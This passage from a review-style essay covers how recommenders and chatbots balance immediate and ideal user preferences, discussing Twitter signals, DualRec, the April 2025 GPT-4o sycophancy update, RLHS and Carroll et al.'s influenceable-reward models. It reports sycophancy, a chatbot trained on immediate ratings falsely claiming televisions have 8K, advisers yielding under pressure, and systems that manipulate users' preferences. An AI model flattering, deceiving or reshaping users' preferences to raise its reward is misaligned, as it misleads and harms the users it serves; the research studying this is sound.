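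This recommender has two learning targets, but neither is the user's ideal preference. Livella and colleagues decided in advance that long sessions were harmful, which was true by design in their simulation. The second target would work against a real user who wanted to spend the evening watching repair tutorials.

### A rarely used button as an anchor

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) starts by assuming that Twitter users almost never value a tweet when they select "See less often" on it. The paper calls such an action an anchor, because its assumed meaning fixes the meaning of all the other signals.

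In their model, a user either values a tweet or doesn't, and nobody observes which. The aim is to estimate the probability that she values it, given everything she did with it. A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose users select "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and the engineer assumes that they value half of the tweets. If they use the button only on the other half, they must use it on 2% of the tweets that they don't value. The engineer can then compare this figure with the rate for each kind of behaviour:

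| What users did with the tweet | Share marked "See less often" | Implied share not valued | Implied share valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0.8% | 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% | 60% |
| Replied to it | 0.6% | 0.6 ÷ 2 = 30% | 70% |
| Retweeted it | 0.2% | 0.2 ÷ 2 = 10% | 90% |

The figures are invented, but Milli, Belli and Hardt obtained the same order when they applied the full method to data from millions of Twitter users. A retweet was the strongest evidence of value, followed by a reply and then a click. The method can also estimate what combinations of actions mean, which a weighted sum like X's can't do. The engineer mainly has to judge what one button means, instead of choosing a weight for every reaction. The assumption that people value half of all tweets matters less, because changing it rescales the estimates without changing the order.

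In the full method, whether someone uses the button can also depend on their other actions, such as opening the tweet first. This requires estimating how often users take those actions on tweets they value and on tweets they don't. The researchers did this by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with an algorithm's choices, assuming that the algorithm's choices were more valuable. They advise caution about this step because, if the algorithm had learned to maximise clicks, people might click on its choices more often without valuing them more.

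People may also be less willing to use the button on content that tempts them. Suppose our reader values none of the gossip she clicks on but selects "See less often" on only 0.4% of it. The calculation in the table would put the share she values at 80%. The anchor is more reliable for content that people find worthless and unappealing, such as spam, than for content they find worthless but hard to resist.

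It is also unclear which preference the button expresses. Someone might use it on a gossip story because she wants to break a habit, or on a thoughtful tweet from a political opponent because she is in no mood for it. Only the first use is clear evidence of an ideal preference. Besbes and colleagues point out that the model estimates only whether people value something, not how much.

Milli, Belli and Hardt built their model on the view that engagement and value differ, so they chose not to judge it by engagement. Instead, they assessed how well it captured the kind of value they had in mind, using standards that social scientists apply to measures of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. This is a sensible way to check a measure, but it can't replace a trial in which people use the resulting feed.

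### Two components and one target

A recommender can have separate fast and slow parts and still learn only actual preferences, as DualRec does. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), who describe DualRec in *Clicking, Fast and Slow*, argue that some clicks are quick reactions to catchy words, while others follow from a closer reading of the headline and a person's long-term interests.

DualRec passes each headline through BERT, a language model with 12 layers. The fast channel uses the output of the third layer, which mostly captures words and short phrases, and gives extra weight to the most striking ones. The slow channel uses the output of the tenth layer, which captures more of the meaning, and averages over all the words. Each channel builds its own profile of the user from the stories she has clicked on. DualRec merges the two profiles, compares the result with each candidate story and predicts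 which story she will click on.

Wu and colleagues tested DualRec on logs from the MSN News website. On the larger dataset, which covers a million users, it ranked a clicked story above a skipped one 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the best other system. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 69.5% and 68.9%. Removing either channel made the predictions worse, especially when it was the slow one.

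Wu and colleagues conclude that both intuitive and analytical behaviour matter for recommendations. Their results show that the two channels hold different information about clicks. But the researchers trained both channels with a single loss that rewards correct click predictions, and did not ask users which clicks they endorsed.

In one example from the DualRec paper, a user had clicked on several stories about crime and accidents, and DualRec correctly predicted that the next click would be on a story about judges and a drunken brawl. This was a successful click prediction, but if the user wished to read fewer such stories, the system would have become better at recommending what the user wanted to avoid.

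Ranking by the slow channel alone would not solve the problem. That channel averages over everything a person has clicked on, so if our reader has given in to gossip every night for a year, gossip will dominate her "analytical" profile too. "Slow" can also describe the machine rather than the user. *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) presents a system that learns when a recommendation is worth extra computation, which may make its predictions more accurate but doesn't change what it predicts.

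DualRec's design could support a second target if engineers trained the slow channel on something other than clicks, such as ideal ratings. They would also have to keep the two predictions separate instead of merging them into one score, so that a designer or the user could decide what to do when the predictions differ.

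## Immediate approval and long-term goals in language models

Chatbot developers can collect ratings as well as clicks, but a rating given at the end of an answer still records what someone feels at that moment. Suppose our reader asks a chatbot whether to stop paying into her pension for a year to afford a long holiday. The chatbot could tell her that she has earned a break, or it could point out that her employer would stop contributing too and estimate what the year would cost her in retirement. If she gives the first answer a thumbs-up because she liked hearing it, her rating is a label for her actual preference.

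Developers could get closer to her ideal preference by changing what they ask her or when. While she is reading, they could ask which answer she would want if she judged both by her plans for retirement. Or they could wait a year and ask her to rate the answer then, when she has seen what happened to her pension. The question about her plans helps if she knows the facts but the pleasant answer tempts her anyway. The delayed rating can also help if the answer misled her, because by then she may have found out.

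### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

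OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Enough weight on this signal could make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, as can happen with a weighted average of actual and ideal preferences.

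OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. Besides using feedback from the buttons, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell from this account how much the buttons contributed.

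Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test had the same weakness as session length in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, because a better result could mean either that the product was serving people better or that it had become harder to resist.

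In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would detect flattery that people tire of, but it might miss flattery they continue to enjoy, unless they were also asked whether they wanted a chatbot that treated them this way.

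### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Few people would defend flattery, but many want a direct verdict on a personal question. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a language model as an authority on matters that depend on their own values and circumstances. They distinguished four kinds of request and described an alternative to each that leaves the judgement to the user. The examples here are invented.

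| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help with a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why is my sister ignoring me? | What might explain my sister's silence? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was I unfair to her? | How might each of us see the argument? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I take the job? | What should I consider about the job? |
| Writing | Write her an apology. | Make my apology shorter. |

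A language model sorted 140,834 messages that 52 people had donated from their chat histories. The share of personal questions in which people asked for a verdict rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. The start of this trend is uncertain because the earliest three months contained only 82 messages from three people.

After seeing a report on their own AI use, 23 of the 52 donors said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. For personal questions, 22 leaned towards a system that helped them reach their own conclusions, 6 leaned towards one that told them what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance. Many donors' actual use therefore differed from their ideal, but a designer who assumed that everyone wanted fewer verdicts would be wrong about a large share of them.

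Before they saw the report, only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the kind of request they made most often. People who answer a survey about whether they want to change their habits may therefore be thinking of habits they don't have.

Chatbots can encourage people to ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one or a balanced one. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. The share also rose over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot. If developers train the next model on ratings from such conversations, it will learn from preferences that the previous model helped to form.

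An experiment with newer models is consistent with this. Participants discussed a real decision with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some knew they were talking to AI, while others believed their partner was human because the researchers had told the model to play a person. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages in the first group and 11.1% in the second. The groups did not differ significantly in their opening messages, so the style of the replies probably explains part of the gap.

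### Training a model to hold back

Cheng and colleagues then tried to make models give fewer verdicts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that someone prefers one answer to another, but calculates each answer's reward from the language model itself:

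r = k · ln(current probability of the answer ÷ original probability of the answer)

"Original" means before this training began, and k is a constant that controls how far the model moves from the original. At first, both rewards are zero and the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Suppose k is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the preferred answer's chance rises to about 53%. Training keeps adjusting the model to make the formula fit the recorded preferences better.

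The researchers collected real prompts that a model had answered with a verdict. For each of the 6,821 prompts in the training set, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an alternative answer that left more of the judgement to the user. The researchers labelled the alternative as preferred and the original as rejected. No user had chosen between the two, so the labels reflected the researchers' view of a better answer rather than an ideal that anyone had reported.

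They trained four small open-weight models in this way: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Afterwards, all four gave fewer verdicts and asked more clarifying questions. But the models that changed most received the lowest scores from ArmoRM, a reward model the researchers used to measure answer quality.

Cheng and colleagues see this trade-off as a sign that reward models favour immediate help over long-term benefit. That is plausible, since a clarifying question delays the answer. But the training may also have made some answers worse, for example by adding unnecessary questions. Reward scores alone can't separate these explanations, so the researchers also asked people.

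The study recruited 200 people and analysed responses from 198. Each person saw ten prompts, each with an original answer and a DPO answer. One randomly chosen group picked the answer they would prefer. The other group picked the answer they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation. The first group chose the DPO answer 46% of the time, and the second group 53%.

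Changing the question therefore narrowly reversed the majority. The published p-values of 0.006 and 0.048 are close to those obtained by treating all the choices in a group as independent, although each person made ten choices. Allowing for this would probably weaken the evidence that the second group favoured the DPO answers. The evidence for the 7-point difference between the groups is stronger, and this difference matters more because it indicates that the two questions produce different labels for the same answers.

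Neither question elicited an ideal preference in the full sense, because the prompts came from other people's conversations and the researchers chose the second group's goal. A participant could judge that an answer would help someone else think independently, even if the participant didn't want that kind of help. To collect ideal-preference labels, researchers would have to ask people about answers to their own questions and let them say which goals they wanted the answers to serve.

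Stating in the prompt that the user wanted to figure the matter out for herself was simpler than DPO and reduced verdicts about as well. Asking models to reason about the user's long-term goals in general made no significant difference. When they had to choose between three possible goals, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a fast answer as the user's goal in 49% to 58% of cases. These larger models can apparently follow a stated ideal, but without one they often assume that the user wants speed.

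### Simulated users who argue against their own goals

Stating the goal may not be enough if the user then argues against it. Kelley and Riedl (2026) built GoalPref-Bench to test this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. In each of its 250 scenarios, an immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. For example, a user might want reasons to buy something but plan to keep to a budget.

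GPT-4o wrote the scenarios from short descriptions of each conflict. Each scenario specified the person's goal and preference, facts she didn't know, and reasons for an adviser to serve the goal or the preference. The reasons for serving the preference included better reviews and user retention. The adviser received all this information, so the test measured whether it would keep to a known goal, not whether it could work out the goal.

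In each conversation, one copy of Qwen3 235B played the adviser and another played the user. The user had instructions to resist any advice that required effort, to ask for shortcuts and to seek reassurance. After each of ten rounds, GPT-4o mini compared the adviser's latest reply with its first one and recorded whether the adviser had given in to the user's immediate preference.

The test had three versions. In the generic version, the adviser knew nothing personal about the user. In the personalised version, it saw a short description of her age, work, personality and other traits. In the third, the user also included details of her supposed life in her objections.

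The odds of the adviser giving in rose by a factor of about 1.4 with each round. Personal objections raised the odds to about 4.6 times those in the generic version (coefficient 1.53), while the description of the user made no significant difference. The adviser therefore abandoned the user's goal because of how she argued rather than because of what it knew about her traits.

Kelley and Riedl tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on other tasks with single replies. On 250 personal advice questions, giving the models a description of the user made their replies warmer and less directive. But when asked which reply more readily accepted the user's view of the problem, the judge picked the personalised one only 26.8% of the time (50% would have meant no difference). Personal details can therefore help a chatbot both to please a user and to question the user's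 assumptions.

All the users in the goal test were synthetic, which limits what the scores mean. GPT-4o was instructed to make the goal genuine and the conflict clear, but a real person may be unsure which of two wishes expresses her ideal. The simulated users also had to keep resisting, whereas real ones might accept good advice or leave. Since the same model played both parts, the objections may have been unusually effective at swaying the adviser.

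An adviser is sometimes right to give in. Suppose it recommends exercise at six every morning, and the user replies that she works nights and looks after a small child. She has given it a reason to change the plan, like the woman who was too tired on Saturday to finish her report. Under the benchmark's instructions, a reply fails if it offers an easier alternative that undermines the goal, so the judge must decide whether a lighter plan abandons the goal or makes it achievable. Real users could say which, but GPT-4o mini has only the goal written in the scenario.

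Kelley and Riedl point out that the judge in their simulated conversations scored warmth and agreement separately, whereas a person in a real conversation may take a sympathetic, heavily qualified answer as approval. An adviser could keep to a user's goal by the judge's standards and still leave her thinking that it had endorsed the shortcut.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when people rate advice rather than what they are asked. They reasoned that people who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can influence the prediction. A model trained on such ratings has an incentive to make people too optimistic.

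Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. Buying an unsuitable one is worth −1 to her, buying nothing is worth 0, and getting a suitable one at the best price would be worth 1. If a chatbot falsely tells her that one model has 8K and she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. She would therefore rate the false answer 0.8 higher than the honest one before delivery, but 1 lower once she finds that the television lacks 8K.

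Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues instead simulated the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A second language model, acting as a model of the world, works out what follows, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
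3. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these comparisons, using DPO or a separate reward model.

The chatbot's answer can't influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer believe something false about the product. A poor simulation may still train the chatbot to behave badly.

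The chatbots were versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 70B simulated both the evaluator and the world. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. When the evaluator rated the interaction immediately, training raised satisfaction but lowered the true value of customers' decisions. In one shopping example, the resulting chatbot falsely stated that two products had 8K resolution. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and true value rose, and the chatbot correctly stated that no product met the requirement.

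Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and used one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. The true value of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

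| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by ratings at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference, but their ratings on a second question, asked a little later, differed by more than a point. This is unusually clear evidence for delayed feedback, partly because the task had a correct answer, which depended on whether the television had 8K resolution.

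The experiment did not involve a conflict between actual and ideal preferences. The shoppers wanted a suitable product both before and after the purchase, but the chatbot misled some of them about which product that was. A delayed rating of our reader's holiday would have to account for more than misleading information, because she might know exactly what a year without contributions would cost, take the holiday anyway and regret it at 65. She might also be glad at 40 and sorry at 65, and developers would then have to choose which rating to train on.

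Simulation is harder for long-term decisions. A program can look up the resolution of a television, but to simulate a person's regret it would need to predict her career, her health and what she will care about in 25 years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Regret can also mislead, because a sensible choice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck.

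### A separate mode for long-term well-being

In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues called on providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary mode could still serve immediate preferences, which Anderson and colleagues consider a reasonable target for coding, summaries and other tasks where people can judge success at once.

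They argue that current training, by default, measures success at the end of a turn, counts mainly the current user's satisfaction, and makes the assistant comply unless a safety rule prevents it. A well-being mode would track delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals, and take account of harm to other people. It would also let the user choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her.

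The proposed training signals differ in the resources they require. Those that require the least are features of single answers that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement, though researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out requires more. Following people over time and comparing whole conversations by how much regret or clarity they produced requires the most.

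Anderson and colleagues illustrate the need for longer records with the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer on any one evening. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation, but rating each reply separately would not show this.

One objection is that providers could get the same result with better instructions and menus, without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval would keep counteracting these features. The prompting results in *LLMs as Oracles* partly support the objection, since stating the user's goal reduced verdicts about as much as DPO did. But the researchers tested the effect on responses to existing prompts, and the adviser in GoalPref-Bench increasingly gave way under pressure even though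 it had access to the goal. Instructions may therefore be too weak for a long argument, even if they are enough for a first answer.

A more serious objection is that a model that second-guesses requests becomes paternalistic. Our reader might ask for a list of cheap flights and get questions about her pension instead. Anderson and colleagues propose three safeguards: users choose the mode, the assistant briefly explains any disagreement by referring to their stated goals or the evidence, and users can overrule the assistant or switch the mode off. They admit that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit both.

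These safeguards work best if the mode is built around the goals a user has stated. But Anderson and colleagues define well-being more broadly, as a person's long-term functioning and life outcomes, and suggest evaluating it with measures such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Someone may sincerely prefer to finish writing a difficult novel even if it makes her poorer and more anxious for years. A mode that optimised her score on such a scale could discourage her from the life she would choose by her own standards.

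Fitting advice to the person may also be harder than making it far-sighted, yet a model that always recommends waiting would be as poor a guide to individual ideals as one that never does. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between sooner and later rewards. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different identities and places.

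By choosing the coach, our reader expresses a second-order preference, as savers do when they lock their money away. But if her right to overrule the assistant lets her dismiss the coach as soon as it questions the holiday, the coach protects her plan only while she is willing to listen. A day's delay before the switch took effect would give her time to reconsider, but it would also make her wait if she had thought the holiday through and the coach was wrong.

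## How much weight each preference should get

A delay before our reader can dismiss her coach gives her ideal preference more weight. The designer of a feed sets that weight with a number, and the simplest rule is again a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × actual preference + w × ideal preference

If the models predict an actual preference of 70 and an ideal preference of 40 for item A, and 55 and 75 for item B, then B ranks first once w, the weight on the ideal preference, exceeds 0.3. Clicks and ratings can't determine w, so the designer needs some other reason to choose 0.2 or 0.4.

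### A fixed weight, a floor or a slider

A platform can use one w for everybody, but its effect depends on how widely each set of ratings varies. If actual ratings range from 20 to 90 and ideal ratings only from 55 to 75, the actual preference will determine most rankings even at w = 0.5. An engineer can rescale both sets to the same range, but that means deciding that a typical difference in wanting matters as much as a typical difference in endorsement. A single weight also ignores how strongly people feel about conflicts between their actual and ideal preferences. Two readers may give a gossip story the same pair of ratings, even though one pays for a program that blocks such stories and the other vaguely thinks she should read fewer of them.

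A feed can instead set a minimum ideal score. With a floor of 50, it drops item A, however tempting, and ranks the remaining items by actual preference. This rule excludes an item rated 49 but treats items rated 51 and 95 as equally good, so prediction errors matter most near the floor. The forests in the news experiment had a typical error of about 30 points. If those errors are normally distributed, readers would give ideal ratings below 50 to about 37% of the articles predicted to score 60. A high floor can also backfire, because people who find nothing tempting in the feed may turn to something worse.

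With a slider, the reader sets w herself, so the platform doesn't have to guess how much she wants her ideals to count. But she may set it to 0.8 on Sunday afternoon and lower it to zero at eleven at night. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the same problem with an AI assistant. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

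Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why letting a person decide in advance which of her two instructions should count can't settle the matter. She would make that decision at a distance from the temptation, as she does when she plans, so it would already favour her plans over her choices in the moment. Appealing to a still earlier decision would raise the same question, and so on without end. A slider that works instantly therefore favours the late-night self, while one that takes effect the next morning favours the Sunday self, and the designer needs an argument for either choice.

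### The argument for putting ideals first

The case for a high w rests on three premises:

1. On reflection, people endorse their ideal preferences.
2. A preference that a person endorses has more authority than one that she merely has.
3. A system that acts on her behalf should serve the preferences with more authority.

People endorse their ideals almost by definition, but it is less certain that they reach the same answer each time they reflect. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

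Researchers often use a choice made a week ahead as a stand-in for an ideal preference, because momentary temptation shouldn't affect it. But here, passing hunger did affect it. An ideal rating that our reader gives at bedtime may likewise partly reflect her tiredness. The premise is most secure for ideals she expresses repeatedly and in different moods.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues mainly object to the claim that ideal preferences have authority. Many behavioural economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and use the result to measure her welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. According to Infante and colleagues, economists who do this model a person as a perfectly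 rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent reasons.

They test the picture on Joe, an ordinary man who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all the available information. He knows how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if these facts don't determine which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, he can take it without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then reveal no fixed preference between cake and fruit.

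The objection also applies to models that equate a user's utility with the judgements of her system 2. Infante and colleagues point out that, in two-system theories, the deliberate system 2 evolved later, on top of the automatic system 1. System 2 may mainly help with difficult decisions, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

One reply, from *The Econ within or the Econ above*, is that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it is based on structural rather than procedural rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could then try to make a person's preferences consistent without supposing that a better reasoner is hidden inside her.

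But consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences should change. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the higher figure could be too high or the lower one too low. Similarly, our reader could resolve her conflict by losing her taste for gossip or by ceasing to disapprove of it.

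A better reply, for a recommender, is that people can state their ideals directly, so the ideals need not be reconstructed. When our reader says she would like to want finance articles more, she speaks as a real person with ordinary psychology. The objection therefore counts more heavily against methods that calculate a hidden preference from choices than against asking her. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two conflicting parts may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more sceptical about using it for everyday inconsistencies.

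If the self that fills in the survey also has ordinary psychology, its answers don't automatically outrank the clicks. Franklin and colleagues write that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. They also cite research by Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) in which emotional decisions could be more consistent than unemotional ones. Authority may therefore be a matter of degree. A designer has good reason to set a high w for a reader who has tried for months to give up gossip, but very little reason to do so for one who moved a slider from 50 to 45.

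### Enjoyment and spontaneity

Some people would give actual preferences more weight because pleasure matters in itself. Infante and colleagues imagine a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate to keep the child's diet balanced. The parent may be right to do so, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake, because it is a real desire for something pleasant. Readers in the news trial also got more enjoyment from the articles that matched their actual preferences.

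A defender of ideals can answer that sensible ideals include enjoyment. If our reader thinks a little gossip is a good way to unwind, she can give it a high ideal rating. Only the pleasures she doesn't endorse get less weight, and she has reasons for not endorsing them.

But people may undervalue pleasure when they think about it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel report that some see choices made ahead of time as the best guide because they avoid lapses of self-control. Others argue that a person can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and that planning makes her too intellectual about it. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice alone cannot resolve the disagreement.

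Rating items one at a time also makes it hard to express a wish for variety or surprise. Our reader may rate twenty articles and put every serious one above every frivolous one. A feed with a high w would then fill all ten places with serious articles, although she might have asked for eight serious ones and two fun ones. An engineer could fix this by also asking for her ideal mixture. Spontaneity is harder to provide this way, because part of its value is that she didn't plan it.

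### When both kinds of choice agree

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to judge welfare without deciding which self is right. They count option x as better for a person than option y only if x is unambiguously chosen over y, meaning that she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice. Where her choices conflict, they accept that the ranking is ambiguous.

For the viewer who halved all future rewards, the thriller was worth 8 on the day, and the documentary 3 that day and 8 the next. Let the documentary's second-day reward be any number r. A week ahead, she picks the documentary if (3 + r) ÷ 2 exceeds 4, so r has to be above 5. On the night itself, she picks it if 3 + r ÷ 2 exceeds 8, so r has to be above 10. If r is 12, she chooses the documentary at both times, so it is unambiguously better. If r is 8, her choices conflict, so the criterion ranks neither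 film above the other.

This approach never overrules a choice, but it helps least where w matters most. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion rather unhelpful for this reason. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that, with present bias, it may give clear answers only over short periods. It might work for procrastination over a few days but would probably not settle questions about retirement saving.

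They suggest ignoring choices that a person made because she misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. A platform could also ignore clicks on a headline that misdescribes its story. But our reader usually knows that a gossip story is gossip, so her clicks on it would still count. The proposal also relies on choices, so a survey answer about her ideals can't replace them. Installing a program that blocks gossip sites would count as a choice.

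A feed has to put something first even when the criterion doesn't rank the items. Infante and colleagues offer a modest approach to such cases, called regularisation. A professional who must act on someone's inconsistent preferences can tidy them into a usable model, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the person really wants. On this view, setting w to 0.5 is a working convention that the designer should be ready to change.

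The remaining premise is that a system should serve whichever preferences have more authority. Even if our reader's ideals have authority over her, it doesn't follow that an app may enforce them. A friend who knows she wants to read less gossip wouldn't normally hide her magazines without asking. The reader would need to have invited the help, and how much help she invites can limit w.

### Her own ideals and an official's nudge

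A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who can put fruit or cake at the front of the counter. They recommend arrangements that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues point out that the director then has to work out what her customers would judge to be better, which their choices don't always show.

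A feed trained on ideal ratings has an advantage here, because it can start from what each person said they would ideally see. An official who wanted better-informed citizens might promote political essays to everyone. But if our reader gives those essays an ideal rating of 20 and woodworking guides a 90, her feed should show her woodworking guides, even if other posts would tempt her more.

The difference shrinks when the platform predicts her ideals from other people's. Bernheim and Rangel discuss replacing a person's choices with those of similar people, but they reserve this for cases such as dementia, where most of her own choices may be unreliable. A recommender does this for every new user. If most users with her habits would ideally read about pensions, the app may recommend articles about them to her even if she has no such wish. It would then treat her much as the official would,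 until she could correct it.

Hidden choices by the designer also weaken the difference. Someone at the company chooses the default setting, the wording of the rating question and the value of w. Hausman and Welch (2010), whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices, and contrast nudging with rational persuasion. If an app silently moves a finance article to the top because people tend to click on whatever comes first, it bypasses the user's judgement even when the article matches her ideal. Telling her why the article is there and letting her undo the change would give her back some control.

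### Which changes of preference a system may cause

So far, w has applied to fixed preferences, but a feed can change both actual and ideal preferences. Our reader may come to enjoy finance after a month of good articles, or stop minding that she reads so much gossip.

Franklin and colleagues argue that how a preference forms matters, as well as whether the person endorses it afterwards. They accept processes that people direct themselves, such as learning and planning their own character. They reject manipulation and induced addiction, and they cite the view that subliminal influence violates autonomy because a person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. By this standard, the app may help our reader acquire a taste for finance if she has asked it to, but it must not train her to crave gossip so that she clicks more.

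An ideal preference is just as open to influence. In a second version of Alice's story, the assistant learns to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up content. The assistant would appear successful if judged by the gap between her actual and ideal preferences, because it has closed the gap by lowering her ideal.

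Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model in which a person's reward function, the rule that scores what happens to her, can change over time and in response to the system. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing them to him scores −100 at first, while he still objects, and +100 at each later step. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them is ahead by the third step, so it converts him. The researchers compared eight possible objectives for a system and found a weakness in each:

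| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, as she is at each step | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's, as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's, as she was at the start | It can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The person's, as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
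| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on her preferences allowed | It often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at this step only | It can favour clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that could arise | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

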